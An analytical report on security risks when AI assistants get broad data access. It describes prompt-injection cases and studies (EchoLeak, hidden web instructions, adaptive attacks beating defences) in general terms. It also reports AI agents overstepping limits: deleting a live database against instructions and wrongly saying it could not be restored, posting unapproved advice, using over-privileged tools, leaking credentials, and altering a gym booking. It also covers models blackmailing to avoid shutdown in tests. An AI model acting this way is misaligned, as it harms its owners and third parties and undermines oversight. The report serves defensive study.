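The best-documented leak of this kind is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal sites and chat messages. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found the vulnerability and reported it privately to Microsoft in early 2025. The fullest descriptions are Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, from its finders, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, from two academics.

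The attack began with an email to an employee. The email contained instructions that seemed meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched for relevant material, found the email and gave the model its text along with the firm's internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's software fetched the address automatically, as it would to display a picture, and the request carried the data out of the firm. Microsoft had two further safeguards, one that removed outside links from answers and one that limited which sites the software could contact, but the researchers found a gap in each.

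Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote the email to match many likely topics, which it found made retrieval more likely, but Ravia gives no figure for how often it worked.

The attack put at risk all the text Copilot had assembled for the conversation, including earlier messages and any files it had fetched. Delegated access did not prevent this, because the employee was allowed to read those files, but it did limit the damage. As Reddy and Gujral describe the system, Copilot could read only what the employee could, so an attack on a trainee would have exposed less than the same attack on the finance director.

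Aim Labs showed that the vulnerability exists by building a working demonstration. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, and the official advisory and the research were published on 11 June. Nobody has shown that a criminal used the vulnerability. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Aim sells protection against this type of attack, and Reddy and Gujral take the details of EchoLeak from Aim Labs' account, so the two descriptions are not independent. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used for a concrete theft of data from a working product, but Willison's list includes earlier demonstrations of data leaks from products in use. Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a major AI product to need no specific action by the user,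 is easier to defend.

Copilot gave the employee no new permissions, so in that sense it revealed exposure that was already there. But an email cannot search the firm's files by itself. Until the firm installed an assistant that read both email and files, an outsider could not use the employee's permissions by sending a few paragraphs of text.

### How often does persuasion work?

EchoLeak shows that an attack can succeed, but not how often. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measures the success rate for a range of models. The researchers, from the companies Smart Labs AI and Open Hippo and the University of Augsburg, built an agent that could search the web and read an internal knowledge base containing a secret about an invented project.

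In each test, a user asked the agent to summarise a web article that contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server. The instructions were in white text on a white background, so a person could not see them but the model could read them. The team tried 89 versions of the instructions, each unaltered and in eleven disguised forms, such as a Hindi translation or a computer encoding, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. It ran each attempt only once, and the agent had no protection beyond the model's own training.

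The attack succeeded in 72.4 per cent of attempts against xAI's Grok 4, 28.3 per cent against a large Qwen model from Alibaba, 14.8 per cent against Meta's Llama 4 Scout, 6 per cent against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 0.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, never revealed the secret.

Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its resistance to the attack. Newer models were not always more resistant either. Grok 4, one of the newer models tested, did far worse than some older and smaller ones. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that the company's training matters more. Disguising the attack usually made it less effective because the model had more trouble understanding what to do. Some versions that worked had been public since 2023.

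The team wrote these attacks in advance and did not adjust them to each model. A real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested what difference that makes against twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. For most of the defences, the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero.

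The team mostly used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Two defences that emphasise the user's real request had held the attack success rate to as low as 1 per cent in a standard test with fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95 per cent of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The best of four filters that scan for malicious text still failed 71 per cent of the time.

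Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario, despite having limited information about the system they were attacking. The automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a subset of the same scenarios.

These percentages aren't comparable with those from the web search experiment, because here the attacker can revise an attack many times instead of trying once. They also come from test environments, not working companies. The team deliberately allowed itself a lot of computing power, and its automated attack on the filters could see how suspicious the filter rated each draft. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. The human results are more worrying in this respect, because the participants succeeded with much less.

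Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows whether the models a company can rent in late 2026 have closed the gap. There are signs of progress against old attacks. Rall and colleagues found that one form of encoding, which used to get past models, now failed even against small ones. But most of the twelve defences also had low attack success rates against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. A firm that reads a reassuring percentage in a supplier's documents should therefore ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks and how many tries they had.

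### A low rate and many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that correctly refuses 99 times in 100, like the one Christodorescu and colleagues describe, is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 attempts. For a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison says is a typical claim for such products, the number of attempts falls to 14. For this reason, Willison calls 95 per cent a failing grade in web security.

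Attempts by email cost almost nothing. Suppose an outsider sends one message to each of a firm's 2,000 employees, whose assistants read their mail. If each message has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 86 per cent.

A model that resists 1,068 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.28 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

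Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt the firm. Because copies of one model tend to fail together, 2,000 identical emails are closer to one attempt than to 2,000. An attacker can get around this by varying the message or, better still, by practising on a rented copy of the same model until something works. Sending many messages also gives the firm more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends logging the model's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers will probably need to refine their methods and their early failures may give them away.

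The calculation also assumes that the assistant reads the message and that a successful attack reaches something valuable. A firm can change both conditions more reliably than it can change the model's judgement.

### Stolen credentials at Salesloft Drift

An attacker who holds an AI system's credentials can use its access without having to persuade the model. In August 2025, intruders used credentials from Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft provides to other businesses. Those businesses had connected Drift to systems that held their customer records.

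The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another. The customer's administrator approves the connection once, and the supplier's software receives a token, a string of characters that grants access. Anyone with a valid token can usually get in without a password or a second proof of identity. The intruders also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new token when the old one expires. With these, the intruders could keep getting in until someone cancelled them.

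According to a client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole tokens that connected Drift to applications including Google Workspace and Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems.

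Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure does not show how many of them lost data, or how much. Unlike EchoLeak, however, this case involved real attackers who took real records.

The thieves' main aim was to collect more credentials, according to researchers quoted in ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data*. These included access keys for Amazon's cloud services and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*). If a customer had pasted a cloud key into a support request, for example, the thieves could use it to enter a system that nobody had connected to Drift. An AI system's reach can therefore extend beyond its listed connectors to anything that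 passwords and keys in the connected records would open.

Google's researchers later found that the campaign had spread to tokens for Drift's other connections. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the researchers advised customers to treat all such tokens as compromised.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, which is accurate but could mislead because the reported attack did not depend on Drift's language model. A simple appointment-booking tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. AI products are a greater concern because they become more useful with every system they can reach, which gives their suppliers a reason to collect many tokens from each customer.

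A supplier like this exposes otherwise unconnected organisations to the same breach. Suppose 700 firms each use a separate supplier, and each supplier has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its customers' tokens. On average, seven firms suffer a breach each year, and the number rarely exceeds fifteen. If all 700 firms share one supplier with the same 1 per cent risk, the average is still seven, but all 700 suffer a breach in one year out of 100, on average, and none do in the other 99.

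A firm's managers should care somewhat how many other customers their supplier has, even though the yearly risk to any one firm is 1 per cent in both cases. A supplier that holds tokens for 700 firms is a more valuable target than a supplier that holds them for one, so it is probably more likely to attract a determined attacker. And when hundreds of firms need investigators in the same week, some will have to wait.

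Each supplier that holds a firm's tokens also adds to these risks. If ten suppliers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their tokens in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 9.6 per cent. The firm can limit what each token allows and cancel it quickly after a warning, but it cannot monitor the supplier's development platform, where this theft began.

### An ordinary flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

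In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, directed its AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, without giving the agent a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 points at which Lilli's software accepted requests, and that 22 of them did not require a login. One of the 22 was open to SQL injection, a weakness that engineers have understood for decades. Lilli's programmers had applied the standard protection to the text that users typed but not to the field names sent with it.

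CodeWall says its agent had full power to read and change the live database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used about $20 worth of AI processing. The company lists the following as exposed:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches
- 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts

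CodeWall reported the vulnerability to McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. It published its findings on 9 March. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but not CodeWall's figures. It told The Stack that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

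Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who was not involved in the test, finds the flaw credible but says CodeWall has not proved its scale. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026) argues that CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could have reached, data it opened and data it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof. The 46.5 million messages could be records its agent retrieved or only a count of database rows, and a reader could easily mistake either for a theft. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour claim, because this type of SQL injection usually extracts information slowly.

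The two companies' statements could both be true. CodeWall says it got live data back, starting with an employee's identifier, which would not count as client data. McKinsey did not mention staff records or system prompts in its statement, and a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs the investigators had. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, CodeWall is less likely to have invented its claims, but this too is Price's account. An outsider can be confident that a serious flaw existed and that McKinsey fixed it. The only source for the size of the exposure is CodeWall, which was looking for customers.

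CodeWall lists 95 configurations as exposed and says separately that its agent could change the database containing the system prompts. The phrase "95 writable system prompts" comes from Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, quoted in The Stack. CodeWall does not claim to have rewritten any of the prompts.

Exploiting Lilli's flaw did not require tricking its model, and a badly built holiday-booking system could have had the same flaw. The potential consequences were much worse in Lilli because conversations, files and instructions could all be reached through one entry point. Unlike the weakness behind EchoLeak, this flaw had a complete fix, which McKinsey could apply within a day of hearing about it.

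### Why writable instructions matter more than readable ones

CodeWall concludes that "AI prompts are the new Crown Jewel assets". CodeWall sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Kiledjian, who doubts much else in its post, also advises firms to protect their prompts as crown jewels. Prompts need this protection because of what someone could do by changing them.

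An attacker who can rewrite a system prompt can do more harm than one who can only read it, because they control how the assistant treats every user. Reading the prompt could help an attacker plan a prompt injection, but the firm loses little and can revise the prompt. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have altered financial advice, stopped Lilli from refusing requests, or made it insert confidential details into text that consultants would paste into documents for clients.

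A person who can edit the prompt also has an advantage over someone who sends a malicious email. The email has to get past filters, turn up in a search and then override the developers' instructions. Some companies train their models to put those instructions first, and Rall and colleagues credit this training for the strong results of OpenAI's models. If an attacker has rewritten the system prompt, the same training helps the attacker, because the model gives the forged instructions the priority meant for the developers' own. A model that is better at resisting malicious emails may therefore follow a forged system prompt more faithfully.

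CodeWall claims that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian thinks this is too absolute, since some organisations log every database change and keep earlier versions of their configurations. A firm could detect a change and reverse it in minutes if it stored approved prompts somewhere the assistant's database account cannot write to and regularly compared them with the live ones. It would then have to work out which answers the assistant had given while the change was live, and which of them had reached clients.

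## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the system?

An AI system with broad access can harm its owner even when nobody attacks it. It can show an employee a file she was not meant to see, delete the wrong data, use stronger permissions than a task needs, or knowingly do something harmful in pursuit of a goal. These failures have different causes, and limiting the system's access prevents some much better than others.

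### Files that staff could always open

An assistant with delegated access can still disclose a confidential file if the person asking happens to have permission to open it, as with the salary spreadsheet that someone in finance saved to a shared folder. Microsoft's advice on preparing for Copilot lists common ways this happens in SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents. A folder can have a wider audience than the site that contains it. Staff can share a file with "everyone except external users", a group that includes the whole workforce. Some files also have no sensitivity label, which other software uses to restrict what people do with them.

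Avanade (2023), a consultancy that works with Microsoft's products, points out that Copilot does not override these permissions. But it makes the files much easier to find.

Suppose an employee has access to 50,000 files, including 50 she was given access to by mistake, and she opens 500 files a year. If she picked files at random, she would come across one of the 50 about every two years. If one of them is a salary spreadsheet, an assistant that searches all the files by meaning could find it the first time she asks what her colleagues earn. Even an innocent question about next year's budget could bring up a list of planned redundancies.

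### How much access goes unused?

The size of this problem depends on how many permissions people hold but don't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that identities use only 1 per cent of their permissions. The figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud computing systems. In that report, an "identity" can be a person or a program, and programs outnumbered people ten to one. More than 60 per cent of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. The 1 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about neglected software accounts than about what an office worker's assistant could open.

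Other measurements of cloud systems give similarly low figures. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90 per cent of identities used less than 5 per cent of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that 2 per cent of permissions were used. Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* reports 5.3 per cent from the security company Permiso, and 2 to 5 per cent for most identities from another, CloudKnox. Microsoft bought CloudKnox in 2021, so Microsoft's and CloudKnox's figures are probably not independent. Microsoft, Permiso and CloudKnox have all sold products that find or remove excess permissions.

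Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, written with the data security company Cyera, is more relevant to an AI assistant because it studies ordinary workplace applications. It covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, 96 per cent of which went unused over 90 days. But in most applications only 4 workers in 100 did anything at all, and those who did left 83 per cent of their permissions unused.

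These figures appear inconsistent. If 4 per cent of workers were active and used 17 per cent of their permissions, the overall share used would be about 0.7 per cent, not 4 per cent. A few heavily used applications might explain the gap, but Oso doesn't publish the breakdown needed to check this. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) has a similar problem. It states that 31 per cent of workers can change or delete regulated data, such as health records, but that only 13 per cent can reach it. Oso applies the 31 per cent to "sensitive data", which makes more sense because that is presumably a wider category.

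Oso counts a permission to read documents as fully used once someone reads one document, even if she could have opened a thousand. The share of reachable records that people open is a better measure for accidental disclosure. Oso found that workers opened 9 per cent of the sensitive data available to them. Its sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access, so other companies may be worse.

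Some permissions are necessary even if they are rarely used. A finance director might need to authorise an emergency payment once in two years, and a 90-day study would count that permission as unnecessary. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) deals with this by using programs' code to estimate which permissions they need. It examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The mean was 683 permissions granted and 2.4 needed, partly because developers use wildcards, which grant every permission of a certain type at once. Only 48 per cent of the applications had more permissions than they needed.

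Oso and Cyera conclude that an agent with an employee's permissions would expose all the data that the employee can open but doesn't. Oso compares a human team that opens 9 per cent of records with an agent that opens 100 per cent, but labels the comparison as illustrative. An agent acts on the requests it receives, so it won't necessarily open every record it can. The unused share therefore shows only how much an agent could disclose.

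### What Copilot has disclosed

Evidence about actual disclosure is weaker. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025), the security company Concentric AI found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The data come from Concentric's own customers. The count presumably includes legitimate uses, such as an employee asking Copilot to summarise a contract she is negotiating, so it doesn't measure how much confidential material reaches the wrong people.

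Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* quotes a more useful estimate from Concentric, that 16 per cent of business-critical data in the average organisation on Microsoft 365 is overshared. This figure also measures the opportunity for harm, but it is an attempt to separate proper access from improper access.

In early 2026, a coding error let Microsoft Copilot's chat feature summarise emails marked as confidential, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. Customers had set rules to keep such emails away from Copilot, but the feature did not apply those rules to the Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft detected the problem on 21 January and began releasing a fix in early February.

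Microsoft said in a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the user had written the messages. But a customer may have had other reasons to keep them out of Copilot. A confidential passage could end up in a summary that the user then forwards, or be exposed to a prompt injection. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, argues that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest software update. Although an organisation can correct its own folder permissions, it can't inspect Microsoft's code.

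### Mistakes with write access

An assistant that can only read data may reveal something it shouldn't, but an agent with write access can also delete the customer database. It might misread an instruction, confuse a test system with a live one, or try to fix an error with a command that makes things worse.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

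Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones. This is a better remedy than a firmer instruction, because an agent with no connection to the live database cannot delete it. Oso cites the case as one reason not to give agents the same permissions as people.

Speed makes such mistakes more frequent even if agents are more careful than people. Suppose, with invented rates, that an employee makes 50 changes a day and gets one in 1,000 seriously wrong. That is one serious mistake every 20 working days. An agent that gets only one in 10,000 seriously wrong but makes 1,000 changes a day would make a serious mistake every 10 days. A firm that judges the agent by its error rate would see an improvement, even though its staff would have twice as many serious mistakes to clean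 up.

### Bad advice at Meta

An agent can also cause damage without making the harmful change itself. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* summarises an incident that The Information first reported in March 2026. A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and it posted a reply without the colleague's permission. The employee followed the flawed advice, and for more than two hours a large amount of company data was open to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

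Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". Both accounts could be true if the data were accessible but nobody misused them. Outsiders don't know what the advice was or how many engineers looked at the data.

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. The agent overstepped by posting its advice to the forum, which Meta could have prevented by denying it permission to write there. But the colleague might then have read the same advice and pasted it into the forum himself. The employee who made the change exposed the data using their own permissions.

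Restricting the agent would therefore have done little about the underlying danger. Requiring a second engineer to approve any change to who can see user data would have been more likely to help, and it would also catch changes based on bad advice from a search engine or a tired colleague.

### Using more access than the task needs

An agent can complete its task correctly and still create unnecessary risk by using a more powerful tool than it needs. In Goel's small experiment, for example, an agent used a general command line it didn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tendency across 11 models and 544 invented scenarios.

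Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and the others have broader permissions or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change, notifies people and keeps a log. It can also write directly to the employee database, or use master credentials to update every company directory at once. Two other AI models and human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were enough to complete each task.

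The researchers also made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a scenario as a failure if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns without first trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest failure rate, at 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

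Errors often led GPT-5.2 to choose a stronger tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, an employee whose expenses form keeps crashing might ask a friend in finance to enter the claim directly.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, seven of which had been in the original study. It also counted how often a model used a stronger tool at any point, including after trying every ordinary one.

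| Model | Stronger tool too early, original study | Stronger tool too early, rerun | Stronger tool at any point, rerun | Finished with ordinary tools only, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
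| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

Some models look worse in the rerun than under the original measure. Kimi K2.5 had an early-use rate of only 18 per cent because it usually tried all the ordinary tools before a stronger one, but it eventually used a stronger tool in 87 per cent of scenarios. The stronger tools were never necessary, because every ordinary tool worked on the second try.

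Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the opposite problem. It rarely used a stronger tool, but it completed only about a fifth of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. A security team would welcome that behaviour, but it would probably frustrate the person who needs the task done.

Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9 per cent to 12.9 per cent in the rerun, which shows how far such rates can depend on the set-up. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies put the tools in different orders and ran the models differently. In the rerun, Llama also often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the attempt before the model could overreach.

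The headline figure also depends on the artificial errors. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in only 8.1 per cent of scenarios, and a larger Qwen model did so in 6.1 per cent. In a firm whose systems rarely fail, such models might behave much better than the headline figure suggests. They would behave worst during an outage, when staff are busy and a rash change is hardest to undo. Neither study measured real damage, because all the tools were simulated. A real agent also often has no choice of interchangeable tools.

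General safety training did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained with another team's method to refuse harmful requests. Both became much less likely to help with harmful tasks, but one model's overreach fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. A request to update a manager's name is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it more cautious about that one.

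More specific measures worked better. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the weaker tools, which cut its rate to 27 per cent. Parkinson and colleagues left the models unchanged but labelled each tool with how powerful it was. The main effect of labels alone was that models tried the ordinary tools first and turned to a stronger one later. When the researchers also told the model to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1 per cent of scenarios with ordinary tools only, up from 18.8 per cent. That is a large gain for a few lines of text, but the model still used a stronger tool in 39 per cent of scenarios.

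### Passwords and waiting lists

Reports from working systems describe similar behaviour, but with weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that NordLayer, a security vendor, says it found with a monitoring product called AI Scout. NordLayer does not name the companies involved, and no one has independently confirmed its account.

In one incident, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file that held the access token it needed. The file also held passwords for live systems, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a data analysis service. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

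When the assistant later worked on a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then advised the engineer to replace them. NordLayer does not report that anyone misused the credentials. Most of the exposure happened because the company kept a token the assistant needed in the same file as passwords it didn't need, and permission to read a file covers everything in it. The rest came from the assistant's own search of the computer's settings.

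In NordLayer's other incident, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages on the company's internal documentation site, but the assistant's official connection did not allow this. The employee asked whether a new access token would get around the restriction, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Here the employee proposed the workaround, so the incident is as much an example of staff impatience as of AI behaviour.

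An agent's overreach can also affect people outside the organisation that runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on computer security, cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant and a gym that had not deployed an agent itself. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. ASD calls this specification gaming, meaning that an agent achieves its stated goal in a way its user did not intend.

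### When a model chooses to do harm

In all these cases the AI system tried to do what someone had asked. More disturbingly, a model might knowingly act against the organisation that uses it. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for this in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025.

In the best-known scenario, an AI agent handled email at an invented company. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that the same executive was having an affair. The agent could accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair.

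In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor. Models did these things less often when directly instructed not to, but they did not stop entirely.

The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the agent few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the compromising information where the agent could hardly miss it, so these rates are not estimates of what an office assistant is likely to do. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the agent's goal, none of the models attempted blackmail. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

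It is also unclear whether the models took the situation seriously. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that it was merely playing a part, because one might expect a model to behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. But what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to what causes its behaviour.

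In 2026 Anthropic reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had resorted to blackmail in this test. That is real progress on one behaviour, but the scenario had been public for months, and newer models are better at recognising tests. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded that the model often said it suspected a test. A perfect score is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the model could not recognise the test.

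### Does broader access make these failures likelier or costlier?

Broader access makes accidental disclosure more likely and more harmful. Each additional folder in the search index may contain a file with the wrong permissions, and the assistant can combine what it finds there with everything else it can access. Correcting the permissions reduces the danger without removing the assistant.

Broad access also makes overreach, where an agent uses a more powerful tool than a task needs, more likely and more harmful. Removing the more powerful tools prevents this completely. If a task occasionally needs one, the firm has to decide whether that task is worth the risk that the agent will also use the tool on tasks that don't need it.

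Broad access has a clearer effect on how much deliberate harm a model can do than on how likely it is to try. Nobody has shown that more permissions make a model more likely to misbehave. But the agent in Anthropic's scenario could attempt blackmail only because it could read the executive's mail and send messages. An agent that handled only invoices would have had no information about the affair or the shutdown.

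How much an agent's access affects the harm from a mistake depends on who carries out the action. At Meta, an employee made the change, so giving the agent broader or narrower permissions would have made little difference to the harm. When the agent itself acts, broader access increases the harm each mistake could do. It can also make mistakes more frequent by giving the agent more kinds of work.

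Those two effects multiply. Suppose each of n connected stores adds a yearly chance e that the agent makes a serious mistake, and each mistake destroys the contents of every store, worth L apiece. For small values of e:

expected loss = (n × e) × (n × L) = e × L × n²

If e is 0.1 per cent and L is £1m, the expected loss is £100,000 a year for ten stores and £400,000 for twenty, so doubling the agent's access quadruples the loss. If each mistake damages only the store where it happens, the expected loss is n × e × L, and doubling the access only doubles it, from £10,000 a year to £20,000.

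Most real mistakes probably resemble the less damaging case, since a command that deletes one database does not usually affect the payroll system. A firm can limit the damage by giving the agent separate credentials for each data store and keeping backups that the agent cannot delete.

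## Do organisations that give AI more access report more incidents?

In surveys, organisations that give AI systems more access report far more security incidents. It is hard to tell whether the access causes the incidents, because these organisations may also use AI more heavily or be better at noticing when it fails.

### Teleport's survey

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) addresses the question most directly. Teleport sells software that controls which people and programs can use a firm's computer systems. In December 2025, it commissioned a research company to telephone 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* (2026) describes them as American.

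Seventy-six per cent of organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that followed least privilege. Teleport's chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, concludes, "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." Teleport would profit if customers agreed, which is a reason to check the figures closely but doesn't make them wrong.

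Teleport defines an over-privileged system as one with more access than it needs. However, it publishes answers to only one question about the amount of access, which asked how the AI's access compared with what a person doing the same work would get. Seventy per cent said the AI had more (51 per cent slightly more and 19 per cent significantly more).

Teleport doesn't publish the size of its two groups, but the other figures imply it. Across the whole survey, 59 per cent of organisations reported an incident. If x is the share in the over-privileged group, then:

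76x + 17(1 − x) = 59, so x ≈ 0.71

That is so close to 70 per cent that Teleport probably formed the groups from the question about human access. If so, most of the "over-privileged" organisations had given their AI only slightly more access than a person would get.

That comparison is a poor test of least privilege. An agent that reconciles accounts for a whole company may need more access than any one clerk. And an assistant with the same access as an employee would pass, even though Oso found that workers open only 9 per cent of the sensitive data available to them. Teleport also does not give separate incident rates for "slightly more" and "significantly more" access, which would have been useful because one would expect the second rate to be higher if access causes incidents.

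### About ten firms behind the 17 per cent

The same calculation gives approximate numbers of organisations. These are inferences from rounded percentages, so each could be off by a few.

| Group | Organisations | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI | About 146 | About 111 | 76% |
| Least privilege | About 59 | About 10 | 17% |
| All | 205 | About 121 | 59% |

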